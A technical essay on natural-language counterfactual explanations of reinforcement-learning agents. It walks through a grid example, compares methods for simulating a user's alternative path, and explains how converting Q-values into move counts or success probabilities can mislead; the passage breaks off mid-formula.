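# Natural-language counterfactual explanations of reinforcement-learning agents

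## What these explanations say, and the terms needed to follow them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives numerical rewards, and learns to prefer the actions that bring more of them. It can become very good at its task while the person watching has no idea why it acts as it does. A natural-language counterfactual explanation helps that person by comparing, in ordinary words, the agent's choice with something else it could have done. For example, if the person asks why the agent didn't take a path they had in mind, the explanation could be that their path takes 10 moves and the agent's takes 7.

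To produce that reply, someone has to define "my path" precisely, simulate or estimate where that path leads, and convert the agent's internal numbers, which are not move counts, into a correct number of moves.

### A grid with two ways to the goal

Picture a floor divided into squares. The agent stands on one of them and has to reach another, the goal, and on each move it steps to a neighbouring square, straight or diagonally. Two routes lead there. One runs east along a corridor and reaches the goal on move 7. The other starts north, through a gate that shuts behind the agent, goes round a wall, and reaches the goal on move 10. The agent has learned to go east; the user would have gone north. Nothing here is random, so the same step from the same square always has the same result. (The gate is there for the sake of the arithmetic. Without it, an agent that stepped north could step straight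 back and still be at the goal by move 9.)

The square on which the agent stands is its *state*. In bigger tasks, the state holds everything the agent can observe. Each possible step is an *action*, and the *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. For example, the agent goes east from the starting square and east again from the next one. The *reward* is the number the agent receives after an action. In this grid, it is 1 for the step that enters the goal and 0 for every other step.

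The agent tries to maximise the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards still to come. If that were a plain sum, both paths would have a return of exactly 1 and the agent would have no reason to hurry. So designers usually add a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, write the return from time *t* as

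$$G_t = \sum_{i=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t-1}\, r_i$$

where $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$, $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, 0.9 in the grid. A reward on the very next move counts in full, so a reward on move 7 has suffered six steps of delay. The agent's path therefore has a return of 0.9⁶ = 0.531, and the user's path has 0.9⁹ = 0.387.

A *Q-value* attaches such a number to a single action. It is the return the agent expects if it takes that action now and follows its policy from then on. At the start, going east has a Q-value of 0.531 and going north has 0.387, because once the gate has shut, even the best policy needs the other nine moves. One standard way to learn these values is Q-learning, for which Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the update rule

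$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\alpha$ sets how far each new experience shifts the estimate. When the bracket reaches zero, the estimates stop changing, and every Q-value equals the immediate reward plus 0.9 times the best Q-value one step later. In the corridor, the last step before the goal is therefore worth 1, the step before it 0.9, then 0.81, 0.729, 0.656, 0.590, and at the start 0.531. These values are exact in the grid, but in large tasks a neural network approximates them and may get them wrong.

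Another way to compare the two paths is to run them. A *rollout* is a simulated run of the agent from a given state, and its *horizon* is the number of future steps it covers. The horizon affects the comparison even in a world this small. After 5 moves neither path has reached the goal, so a 5-move rollout would show no difference in reward. After 8 moves only the agent's path has reached it, and a rollout needs a horizon of 10 to show the user's path reaching it too.

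### Why "0.531 against 0.387" explains nothing

The agent goes east because east has the larger of those two numbers. The numbers are almost useless to a layperson and may even be misleading, because 0.531 looks like a 53% chance of something. It isn't a probability, and both paths are certain to reach the goal.

The size of the gap doesn't help the user either, because it also depends on the discount factor and the reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same two paths score 0.941 and 0.914, which looks like a near tie. With the original discount factor and a reward of 100 instead of 1, they score 53.1 and 38.7. The floor, the walls and the number of moves are the same in every case. The user could work out from the original scores that one path takes three extra moves, since 0.387 divided by 0.531 is 0.9³, but only if they knew the discount factor and knew that the only reward comes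 at the end.

Real agents produce numbers that are even harder to read. In *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Introspection in a Non-episodic Task* (2021), nine agents learned to destroy a swarm of aliens in a game. By the end of training, the average Q-values for all actions lay between 6.85 and 7.15, a range the paper calls "meaningless to explain the agent behavior". The paper therefore converts Q-values into an estimated probability of success, as *Explainable robotic systems* (2020) had done. *Introspection-based Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Episodic and Non-episodic Scenarios* (2022) also uses Q-values to estimate the distance to the reward.

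Even after any such conversion, the agent may lack the concepts a user would expect in an explanation. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that crosses a grid while avoiding traps and a monster. The agent takes a sensible route, but it works only from coordinates and numerical rewards, so it has no concept of a monster to mention. Counting moves is easier because moves are already part of both the agent's world and the user's vocabulary.

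### Why people ask "why this rather than that?"

The reply about 10 and 7 moves is *contrastive* because it explains the agent's path relative to another one. Miller (2021), in *Contrastive explanation*, reports that an earlier survey of more than 250 papers from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science found contrast to be perhaps the most important fact about how people explain things to each other. People ask "Why P rather than Q?", not just "Why P?", though they often leave Q unsaid. P is called the *fact*, and Q is called the contrast case or *foil*, or, in plainer English, the *alternative*.

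Miller gives two reasons for the habit. The first is that people ask when something surprises them, and the alternative they name shows what they expected. A user who asks "Why not my path?" presumably thinks the northern route is at least as good, maybe because they haven't noticed the wall. The second is that the explanation can be shorter, because it can leave out everything the two cases share. The philosopher Peter Lipton held that to explain why P rather than Q, one should cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Miller's example is a program that labels a picture as a crow. Beak, feathers and feet are good evidence for a crow, but they don't answer "Why a crow and not a magpie?" well, because magpies have them too. The magpie's white colouring is a good answer. In the grid, both paths start on the same square, avoid the walls and collect the same reward of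 1, but they differ by three moves.

The philosopher Dennis Temple argued in 1988 that the contrastive question "Why P rather than Q?" is just an ordinary why-question about the combined fact "P and not Q". Lipton replied that answering the combined question requires a full account of P and a full account of why Q didn't happen, which is far more than the person asking wants. I think Lipton's point matters in practice for anyone building an explanation program. Miller warns in his earlier survey, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), that supplying two complete explanations fails to take advantage of the contrast. For example, a program that printed all the squares of both routes would give the user seventeen moves to read and leave them to find the difference.

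An explanation also has to address the contrast the questioner has in mind. Miller retells a story in which a journalist asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton supposedly replied that this was where the money was. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed anything at all. Similarly, "Why did you go east?" could mean east rather than north, or east rather than staying put, and "mine takes 7 moves" answers only the question about north.

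Miller mentions that MYCIN, an expert system documented in 1984, already let users ask why it hadn't done something. He criticizes newer work because most of it computes an alternative without stating how it differs from the fact. By this standard, "Your path reaches the goal on move 10" is incomplete because it doesn't compare that path with the one the agent took. Miller also separates questions about an imagined alternative from questions about two things that actually happened, such as "Why did you go east today when you went north yesterday?" In 2021 he knew of no work in AI that addressed the second kind. "Why not my path?" is the first kind, since nobody has taken the northern route.

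### Three meanings of "counterfactual"

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. Papers on reinforcement learning differ in what that "something" is, and readers can easily miss that two papers address different questions.

A counterfactual can change the agent's action while keeping the situation the same, and the explanation then describes what would follow. "Yours takes 10 moves" is an explanation of this kind. Van der Waa and colleagues give the sample question of why the agent goes up and then right instead of going right to the wall and then up. Their method simulates both courses and compares the consequences. *TalkToAgent* (2025) extends this approach to vaguer requests, such as what would happen if the agent behaved more conservatively, and to replacing the whole policy with a simple on-off controller. *Counterfactual Explanations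 for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for alternatives that would have turned out better than what the agent did. This is useful for finding faults in an agent, but the path a user proposes will often be worse than the agent's.

The explanation can instead change the state. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, define a counterfactual state as a minimally changed version of the current state in which the policy picks a different action. In their example from the arcade game Space Invaders, the agent moves left and shoots, but it moves right if one enemy is removed. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, show a Pacman agent that avoids the quickest route to a pill. In an altered image without the ghost, the agent takes that route, so the user learns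 that the ghost was the reason it didn't before. Both methods train a neural network to produce the altered image.

Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, point out that two states can look nearly identical and still be many moves apart. Their method therefore searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to the altered one. It favours sequences that are short, that the agent's own policy would be likely to take, and that reliably end in a state where the agent makes the desired choice. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) instead generates an earlier state from which the agent would have chosen the user's action.

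For the grid, a changed-state explanation might read: "If something had blocked the corridor, I would have gone north." This is true and may be worth knowing, but the user still doesn't learn that going north takes 10 moves. Olson and colleagues acknowledge this limit, saying they do not focus on the long-term effects of following a policy. Their term "counterfactual action" can also mislead. They use it for the action the agent would choose in the altered state, whereas in a comparison of paths it means a different action in the actual state.

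The last candidate is the goal, or the agent's preference among several goals. In *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin and Dusparic describe a grid where the agent fetches a key and opens a lock. Some squares are ice, which carries a small probability of a large penalty, but the agent crosses them anyway. The features of its current square don't fully explain this choice, because it also depends on the agent preferring speed to safety. The counterfactual is that the agent would have gone around the ice if it had preferred safety to speed. The seven-move grid has only one reward, so this kind of explanation doesn't apply there unless a second consideration is added.

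The explanations discussed below change only the action, keeping the state and the goal the same. Some writers would not call these counterfactual. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reserves that word for minimal changes to the input that lead to a different outcome. It calls an explanation of the difference between two outcomes contrastive, and notes that people often conflate the two. By that definition, the reply about 10 and 7 moves is purely contrastive. The reinforcement-learning literature is mostly less strict. "Yours takes 10 moves" does describe something that never happened, so the looser usage seems fine as long as one says what has changed.

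### How much work there is

Few papers explain reinforcement-learning agents with counterfactuals. Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers, with 2024 as the cut-off year, and found six that compare the agent's sequence of states and actions with a counterfactual sequence, and five more that generate counterfactual states. Thirteen works explain whole sequences, counterfactual or otherwise, while 90 explain single actions and 176 explain policies. Saulières suspects that this imbalance reflects the influence of research on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, where the usual aim is to explain one decision or the entire model. A classifier only makes a prediction, so it has no sequence of states and actions to explain.

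The count of six is a little low, because it depends on how the papers are classified. Saulières places a method by Amitai and colleagues under explanations of single actions, although it shows the user what would have followed from a different action. The same category includes a group of methods that compare two actions reward by reward. *TalkToAgent* and the paper on continuous actions appeared after the cut-off. Even so, the field is small, and most of its work has been on small problems. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far applied counterfactuals in reinforcement learning only in simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games. This claim concerns counterfactuals that change the state. Work that compares actions has gone slightly further, and Amitai and colleagues used a simulated highway.

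Of the six methods, only the one by van der Waa and colleagues and a later one by Alabdulkarim and Riedl build the alternative from the user's own question. Three of the others use an algorithm to search for an alternative, so the path they compare with the agent's may not be one the user had in mind.

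## Choosing the alternative and working out what the agent would then do

To simulate "my path", a program can fix one action and let the agent choose the rest, or it can fix every action. The two methods may give different answers to the same question.

### One forced action

The easiest alternative to choose is the agent's own second choice, because it needs no input from the user. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) uses this alternative in a method called COViz. COViz saves the state of the simulated world, makes the agent take the action with the second-highest Q-value, and lets the policy choose the later moves. It then returns to the saved state and runs the agent's preferred action, so that a video can show both futures. The method assumes that the second-best action is the most likely alternative, and often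 the most informative one for non-experts.

This assumption fails in the grid if the square west of the start is free. An agent that steps west and comes back reaches the goal on move 9, so west has a Q-value of 0.9⁸ = 0.430, which is higher than the 0.387 for north. The program would then explain why the agent didn't go west, even though nobody had suggested that it should.

Amitai and colleagues say that COViz could use an action picked by the user instead, but they leave this for later work. In the grid, the program would force the step north and then let the agent choose its own moves. The gate shuts, so the agent goes round the wall and arrives on move 10, which is the right answer. The Q-value of north estimates the return from this same course.

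Without the gate, and assuming that walls prevent diagonal short cuts, the forced step north leaves the agent 8 moves from the goal if it turns back and 9 if it carries on round the wall. It therefore turns back and arrives on move 9. The explanation "Going north takes 9 moves, mine takes 7" is then true, but it describes stepping north and turning back. The user asked about the path round the wall, which takes 10 moves.

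Amitai and colleagues ran into this problem in a driving simulation. When they picked situations by the gap between an agent's Q-values, the agent returned to its original course so quickly that the two runs were almost identical. They switched to situations where the two runs end in states to which the agent assigns very different values. This produces better videos, but it doesn't help a user who asks about a particular situation in which the agent turns back. As a remedy, they suggest forcing a sequence of actions.

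### Lessons from planning

Researchers had already met this problem in planners, which are programs that use a model of the world to work out a whole sequence of actions. In *Explainable Planning*, Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) proposed inserting the user's action into the plan and replanning from there, but noticed that the planner might simply undo the action. One fix is to forbid a return to the state where the user changed the action. In the grid without a gate, the agent could then not go back to the starting square and would have to continue north. In other problems, the planner can still rejoin its old plan a few steps later by another route. Fox and colleagues would then report the cost of each stretch of the plan or let the user insert further actions.

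Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni (2018), in *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions*, tried several ways of building a plan around the user's action. In their example, two trucks deliver two packages to different places in 62 time units. The user wants to see a plan that keeps one truck in reserve, so they ask why package 1 doesn't go into truck 1, which already holds package 2.

If the planner replans from the beginning and only has to include that action, it swaps the packages and still uses both trucks. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) uses this kind of requirement. Performing the action sets a marker, which must be set for the plan to reach the goal. Borgo and colleagues warn that a planner may even add the action at the end, so they also let the user set a time window. The window makes no difference in the truck example, because the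 user's action only means "use one truck" when the other package is already aboard.

Keeping the original plan up to the user's action and replanning the rest works here, with one truck delivering both packages in 104 time units. But when Borgo and colleagues placed one driver far from the trucks, the new plan still included a wait of 60 time units for that driver to walk over, although another driver was already there. The program had kept this walk from the original plan. Replanning the earlier part as well removed the wait.

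Some users care more about a feature of the course than about any single action. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), on collision avoidance for ships, starts from the candidate courses the ship's planner has already generated. To explain why the ship didn't turn to port, for example, the program keeps only the candidates that turn to port and picks the one the planner rates best. This seems fair to the user because it compares the planner's choice with the best available version of the alternative.

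### Longer instructions

*TalkToAgent*, which uses language models to turn questions into simulations, can override the agent for longer. In its test system of four connected water tanks, the user can ask what would happen if pump 1 ran at a voltage of 2.5. The program holds that voltage for 200 seconds, or ten of the agent's decisions, and then returns control to the policy.

For a request such as "more conservative", *TalkToAgent* smooths the agent's actions:

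$$a_t^{new} = a_{t-1}^{new} + \alpha\,(a_t - a_{t-1}^{new})$$

Here $a_t$ is the agent's original action. If the last altered voltage was 2, the agent's original action is 4 and $\alpha$ is 0.3, the pump receives 2.6. Values of $\alpha$ above 1 make the behaviour more aggressive. A language model sets $\alpha$ based on the user's words, and GPT-4.1 extracted such settings with 100% accuracy on queries that the researchers generated. However, the method treats "conservative" as "changing slowly", while an operator might mean "keeping the tanks well below the rim".

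In the grid, the program can set all ten moves of the northern route and count them. This works because nothing in the grid is random and the user has named every square. If a monster were moving around the grid, a fixed list of moves might lead the agent into it, and the user would need a rule for what to do in squares they hadn't thought about.

### A policy that leans towards the user's suggestion

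Van der Waa and colleagues build such a rule. For their sample question, about going right to the wall and then up, the method creates a second set of Q-values, $Q_I$, which favours going right in general and going up once there is a wall on the right. It adds them to the Q-values the agent has learned, $Q_t$:

$$Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a)$$

The agent then uses $Q_f$ to choose actions in its usual way, which gives the alternative policy. The program simulates this policy alongside the original one for a fixed number of steps.

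To obtain $Q_I$, the program simulates the agent from the current state $s_t$ and rewards it for taking the user's action:

$$R_I(s_i,a_f) = \frac{\gamma_f}{\gamma}\, w(s_i,s_t)\,\big[R(s_i,a_f) - R(s_i,a_t)\big]\,(1+\epsilon)$$

In this formula, $s_i$ is the simulated state, $a_f$ is the user's action and $a_t$ is the agent's original one. $R$ is the ordinary reward, $\gamma$ is the agent's discount factor, and $\gamma_f$ is a separate discount factor for $Q_I$. The weight $w$ shrinks with the distance $d$ from the current state:

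$$w(s_i,s_t) = e^{-\left(d(s_i,s_t)/\sigma\right)^2}$$

The weight is 1 at the current state, 0.37 at distance $\sigma$ and about 0.0001 at distance $3\sigma$. So $\sigma$ sets how far the user's influence reaches before the agent gradually returns to its own policy. Van der Waa and colleagues advise simulating at least $3\sigma$ steps. The parameter $\epsilon > 0$ sets how strongly the agent should prefer the user's action to its own. According to the paper, a $\gamma_f$ of 0 forces the agent to take the user's action as long as the agent is near the current state. With a $\gamma_f$ near 1, the agent may do something else first if this gives it more chances to take the user's action later.

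The reward formula, as printed, doesn't do this. The bracket should measure how much value the user's action must gain to match the agent's, but it subtracts the immediate reward of the agent's action from that of the user's. In the grid, both rewards are 0 until the last step, so $Q_I$ stays at 0 and the agent goes east as before. If the user's action has the lower immediate reward, the formula penalises it. Setting $\gamma_f$ to 0 makes the entire reward 0, so it can't force the agent to do anything. A plausible repair is to drop the ratio of discount factors and replace the bracket with the gap between the agent's own Q-values, $Q_t(s_i,a_t) - Q_t(s_i,a_f)$.

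This example applies the repaired method to the grid without a gate, with $\epsilon$ = 0.5 and counting only the immediate bonus for each action. At the start, the bonus for going north is 1.5 times the gap, so the agent goes north. On the next square, turning back is worth 0.9⁷ = 0.478 and carrying on is worth 0.9⁸ = 0.430, a gap of 0.048. If $\sigma$ is 1 square, the weight here is 0.37 and the bonus for carrying on is 0.026. This is smaller than the gap, so the agent turns back, as it did after the single forced step. If $\sigma$ is 3, the weight is 0.89 and the bonus is 0.064, so the agent carries on. One square later, the northern route is the shorter way anyway, so the agent completes it in 10 moves. The user would therefore hear "9 moves" or "10 moves" depending on the value of $\sigma$, which they never see.

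Van der Waa and colleagues give two reasons not to simply force the agent to take the user's suggested actions. A forced agent can't briefly depart from the suggestion, even when this would let it follow the suggestion more often later. Forcing also bypasses the agent's way of choosing actions, so the simulation no longer shows how the agent would be expected to behave. These are good reasons when the suggestion is a general tendency, or when chance may take the agent to states the user didn't consider.

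But the user in the grid asked about a specific path, so the program should force all ten moves. Any departure from that path would answer a different question. If the user instead wonders what the agent itself would do after a step north, the program should force only the first move, and "I'd turn back and need 9 moves" is a good answer. The leaning policy also takes more work, since each new question requires training a separate $Q_I$ in a model of the world. Van der Waa and colleagues hadn't yet tried it on complex tasks.

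### When the user has not named an alternative

Some users have no path in mind and want to know how things could have gone better. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) takes a recorded run and finds the best alternative that differs from it in at most $k$ actions. The program works backwards from the last step and tracks how many changes remain. In each state, it either repeats the recorded action or uses one change to choose a better action.

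Hong and Wang (2024), in *Personalized Path Recourse*, object that this requires going through every state and action, which is impossible in large tasks. They also think that counting changed actions often means little. If the agent's first move is north instead of east, a later move east is the same action on a different square. Their own method compares the squares visited. It trains a new agent to find a better path, using the reward

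$$R = R_{goal} + \lambda_{path} R_{path} + \lambda_{policy} R_{policy}$$

where the two $\lambda$s are adjustable weights. $R_{goal}$ measures how well the new path does. $R_{path}$ is $1/(d+1)$, where $d$ is the number of squares one has to insert, delete or replace to turn the old path into the new one. $R_{policy}$ is positive for actions that the original agent would choose more often than chance and negative for those it would choose less often. In the grid, the user's path and the agent's share only their first and last squares, so $d$ is 9 and $R_{path}$ is 0.1.

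Hong and Wang tested the method on a grid where a taxi driver earns 80 for reaching the destination and 30 for picking up money on the way, and loses 1 for every other step. Starting from a bad path, the method sent a driver used to highways along the highway and a beginner along local roads. Both new paths improved the result. The method scored higher on reaching the goal and on matching the driver's habits than the one that changes at most $k$ actions. It only handles discrete states and requires the original agent's policy. Hong and Wang call their aim "recourse" rather than explanation, which seems right, since a better path doesn't explain why the driver took the bad one.

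One can also search for a different policy instead of a different path. *BXRL* (2026) describes COUNTERPOL, a method that finds the smallest change to a policy needed to achieve a chosen return.

Actions such as insulin doses need another measure of similarity, because a dose can be slightly higher or much higher. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* measures each change relative to the original action and adds up the results:

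$$D = \sum_t \frac{|a_t - a'_t|}{|a_t| + \delta}$$

A small $\delta$ prevents division by zero. Raising a dose from 0.10 to 0.12 units adds about 0.2 to $D$. The method trains a new policy to get a high total reward while keeping $D$ low. A doctor can prescribe the dose for certain states, and the new policy then chooses doses only in the others. In one example of an hour of a diabetes patient's treatment, the total reward rises from 12.8 to 13.7 with a $D$ of 1.13. The altered treatment also follows a rule to inject 0.03 units whenever blood glucose is below 100 mg/dL.

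The researchers tested the method on simulated patients and on Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025), a plain-language account by one of them, reports that the method found a better alternative in "over 50–80%" of test cases. In the Lunar Lander test with a single environment, it found a better sequence for 81% of the recorded runs, but running the original policy again did so for 61%. When the method had to use fixed actions in certain states, it found a better sequence for 31%. The test set contained only 12 runs, and a run counted as improved if at least one of several attempts succeeded. A better outcome is therefore weak evidence that the changed actions caused it.

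In the grid, a search for improvements would find nothing because no path is shorter than 7 moves, and the user's question about the north would go unanswered.

### A software library tried on bike sharing

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* presents EARL, a library of four methods for finding altered states. One is a new version of GANterfactual-RL that accepts lists of numbers instead of images. The other three are the original RACCER, which searches a tree of possible futures, and two variants. RACCER-Advance replaces the tree with an evolutionary algorithm, and RACCER-Rewind goes back several steps to look for a different past that would have led to a different decision.

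The researchers tried all four methods on a simulation of New York's bike-sharing system with five stations. The agent decides how many bikes, up to ten, to move from one station to another. For 100 selected situations, each method found an altered state 99% of the time. GANterfactual-RL needed more than half a day of training and then took less than a millisecond per explanation, but 18% of its states broke basic rules, such as the limit on how many bikes a station can hold. The RACCER variants needed no training and produced no states that broke these rules, but they took between 35 and 191 seconds per explanation.

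In this test, the researchers accepted any altered state in which the agent acted differently. An operator who asked why the agent hadn't sent five bikes to station 3 might therefore get a state in which it sends two bikes to station 4.

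## Converting an action's value into a number of moves or a chance of success

Forcing a course of action and observing what follows requires a simulator, which isn't always available. But many agents have already learned Q-values, and in the grid a Q-value depends only on the distance to the goal, so a program can calculate the distance from the Q-value. *Explainable robotic systems*, by Francisco Cruz and three colleagues, does this and then converts the distance into a probability of success. In the grid, this method gives the exact distance but not the exact probability.

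### From a value to a distance

Suppose the agent gets only one reward, $R$, for reaching the goal. Every step of delay multiplies that reward by the discount factor, so after $n$ steps of delay

$$Q = R\,\gamma^{\,n}$$

and, solving for $n$,

$$n = \log_\gamma \frac{Q}{R} = \frac{\ln (Q/R)}{\ln \gamma}$$

In the grid, $R$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Going east has a Q-value of 0.531, so $n$ is 6, and going north has a Q-value of 0.387, so $n$ is 9.

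These aren't yet the move counts, which are 7 and 10. The paper describes $n$ as the distance to the reward in actions, but a reward on the very next move has suffered no delay, so $n$ is 0 when one move remains. A program has to add 1 before it prints the length of a path. If it only prints the difference it can skip this, because 9 − 6 and 10 − 7 are both 3. The reward also drops out of the difference:

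$$n_{north} - n_{east} = \log_\gamma \frac{Q_{north}}{Q_{east}}$$

If the designer set the reward for reaching the goal at 100 and the program wrongly assumed it was 1, both move counts would be negative, but the user would still correctly learn that their path takes 3 more moves.

The count describes what the agent would do after the first step, which may differ from the path the user had in mind. In the grid without a gate, the Q-value of going north converts to 9 moves because the agent would then turn back. No formula can recover the user's 10-move path from that Q-value.

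The values also take time to converge. *Explainable robotic systems* tests the conversion on a simulated robot that has to reach a table on a floor with six rooms. Two symmetric routes lead to the table, each through two middle rooms, and every middle room has an exit that ends the run in failure. The robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching the table and −1 for leaving the floor. The estimated distance to the table was more than 50 actions early in training and fell to nearly the minimum over 300 runs.

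Even nearly accurate Q-values can produce a misleading comparison. For this task, *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (Cruz, Young and colleagues, 2022) reports a Q-value of 0.744 for going left at the start and 0.621 for going right. These convert to 3.8 and 5.5 moves, but both routes take 3. If the robot said the left route was nearly two moves shorter, it would be describing an accident of its training rather than a difference between the routes.

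Longer training wouldn't remove all of the excess. The robot learns by SARSA, which updates each value towards the value of the action the agent takes next, rather than the best action, as Q-learning does. It also chooses actions partly at random, favouring better ones. With the paper's settings, a fully trained robot next to the table would still stay in the same room more than a third of the time. Its Q-values include these delays, so the estimated distance to the table from the start would be about 4 moves. This estimate is fair for the robot during training, but too high once it stops exploring.

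### When the move count is wrong

A Q-value combines the distance to the goal with the chance of getting there. If the agent reaches the goal with probability $p$, and otherwise gets nothing, then

$$Q = p\,R\,\gamma^{\,n}$$

Suppose the corridor in the grid has a trapdoor that ends one run in five. Going east is then worth 0.8 × 0.531 = 0.425, and the conversion adds $\log_{0.9} 0.8$ = 2.1 moves to the estimate. The user is therefore told "9 moves" for a route that never takes more than 7. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same trapdoor adds 22 moves.

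No formula can recover both the number of moves and the chance of success from a single Q-value. A 7-move path with a 73% chance of success has a value of 0.387, the same as the 10-move path in the north, which is certain to succeed. Distinguishing them requires information beyond the Q-value.

In one version of the six-room task, 10% of moves go astray. From the first room on the left-hand route, the robot is two moves from the table, but the Q-value for the correct move is 0.8166, which converts to 2.9 moves. Part of the extra 0.9 is real delay, since a move that goes astray can delay the robot. The rest comes from runs that end at an exit and from the robot's exploration, and a reader can't tell from the Q-value how much each contributes.

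Even when the agent always arrives, the converted number of moves can be far from the average. Suppose a route takes either 2 moves or 20, with equal odds, for an average of 11. Its value is the average of 0.9 and 0.9¹⁹, or 0.518, which converts to only 7.3 moves. The result is low because discounting gives the quick arrival much more weight than the slow one. The agent values this route more than one that always takes 8 moves, which is worth 0.478, so the Q-values are a correct guide to its choice. But an explanation that said the agent had picked the quicker route would be wrong, because the chosen route takes three moves longer on average.

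The conversion also magnifies errors in the Q-values, especially when the discount factor is close to 1. A 5% error shifts the count by about half a move when the discount factor is 0.9, but by about 5 moves when it is 0.99. So with a discount factor of 0.99, if a neural network overestimated the value of the grid's northern path by 5%, the program would report 5 moves for a path that takes 10 and tell the user that their path is shorter than the agent's.

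### Step costs and extra rewards

Many designers give the agent a negative reward for every move, which makes the formula give the wrong number of moves. Suppose each move in the grid has a reward of −0.04, in addition to the reward of 1 at the goal. The value of going east drops to 0.323 and that of going north to 0.127. The formula converts these values to 11.7 and 20.6 moves, a difference of about 9 moves instead of 3.

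If the program knows the cost $c$ of a move, it can correct for it. For a path of $m$ moves that is certain to reach the goal, the exact solution is

$$m = \log_\gamma \frac{Q + c/(1-\gamma)}{R/\gamma + c/(1-\gamma)}$$

With the values above, this gives 7 and 10 again.

No conversion is necessary if every move brings a reward of −1, reaching the goal brings nothing extra, and there is no discounting. The Q-values are then −7 and −10, and the program only has to drop the minus sign to get the number of moves. When chance affects the length of the route, the result is the true average, so the route of 2 or 20 moves has a value of −11. The original formula would not work here, because it would require taking the logarithm of a negative number or dividing by a final reward of zero.

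The program can't correct for rewards along the way as easily, because it would need to know when the agent collects them. If there is a coin worth 0.2 on the third square of the northern route, going north becomes worth 0.549, more than going east, so the agent takes the 10-move path. The formula converts 0.549 to 6.7 moves. A user who asks why the agent didn't take the corridor would be told that the agent's path is slightly shorter, when it is actually three moves longer and has a coin on it.

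This problem arises in *Explainable robotic systems*, where a robot arm sorts six objects onto two tables. The arm earns 0.4 for each of the first five objects and 1 for the last, or 3 in total, and it needs at least 18 steps. If it places one object every three steps, a faultless run has a discounted return of 1.12. Using the total of 3 for $R$, the formula gives 10.4 moves instead of 18.

The arm's neural network ends in a softmax layer, which forces the Q-values it outputs for the four actions to add up to 1, so it can't represent a return of 1.12. Its output can still be used to rank the actions, but a distance or probability calculated from it has no clear meaning.

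### Counting successes

*Explainable robotic systems* offers three ways to estimate an action's probability of success, for people who want to know whether the action works rather than how long it takes. One uses the agent's episodic memory, a record of its training runs. Cruz, Dazeley and Vamplew (2019) had already introduced this method in *Memory-Based Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, where they also used the memory to find the number of moves to the goal.

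For every action in every state, the program counts how often the agent took it, $T_t$, and how many of those times belonged to a run that reached the goal, $T_s$. The estimate is

$$P_s = \frac{T_s}{T_t}$$

*Explainable Robotics Systems in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (Cruz, 2023) gives an example from a 3-by-4 grid. From the starting square, going down has a 73.6% chance of success, going right has 65.6%, and going up or left has 0%. The robot can then explain that it didn't go left because that has no chance of success, whereas going down has a 73.6% chance.

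The paper treats these counts as the standard for its other two methods because they come from real runs. But they cover all of training, including runs from before the agent had learned to reach the goal. Suppose training in the seven-move grid stops every run after 30 moves. The agent starts east in 200 runs and reaches the goal in all but the first 50. The estimate for going east is 75%, although the trained agent never fails. It would take another 800 successful runs to raise the estimate to 95%. If the agent tried north 40 times, mostly early on, and reached the goal in 10 of those runs, the estimate for north is 25%. The user would wrongly hear that their path usually fails.

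This distortion shows up in the six-room task. After 50 runs, the estimated chances of success from the starting position were 48% for left and 70% for right. In the version where some moves go astray, they were 69% for left and 51% for right. The routes are symmetric, so neither direction is better. The researchers attribute the difference to which route the agent happened to explore first. The gap disappeared by the end of training. An explanation given after 50 runs would therefore accurately reflect the robot's experience but wrongly suggest that one direction was better.

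Exploration can lower the estimates even when training is long. In *Explaining Agent's Decision-making in a Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Scenario*, Muñoz, Portugal and colleagues (2022) applied the method to a spaceship that has to leave an area with black holes, fetch a shield and reach a wormhole. They report an exploration rate of 0.7, which normally means that the agent picks a random action 70% of the time. One square on the way out has black holes to its left and right. Half of the random actions there destroy the ship, so even an agent that knows the best route would lose the ship on 35% of its visits to that square. The counts include these losses from exploration, while the user presumably wants to know how the agent will perform once it is deployed.

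To remedy this, counting could start only after training, with exploration switched off, but the agent in the seven-move grid would then always go east, and the memory would contain nothing about north.

*Explainable robotic systems* rejects counting for large tasks because the memory it needs grows with every run. That growth seems avoidable, since the printed algorithm empties its list of actions at the start of each run and could keep only the two tables of counts. The more serious problem is that a robot with a camera may never see exactly the same state twice, so the counts for any one state may never build up.

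### Learning the chance directly

Another option is to learn the probability of success alongside the Q-values. The program keeps a second table, $\mathbb{P}$, and updates it after every action:

$$\mathbb{P}(s,a) \leftarrow \mathbb{P}(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(\varphi + \mathbb{P}(s',a') - \mathbb{P}(s,a)\big)$$

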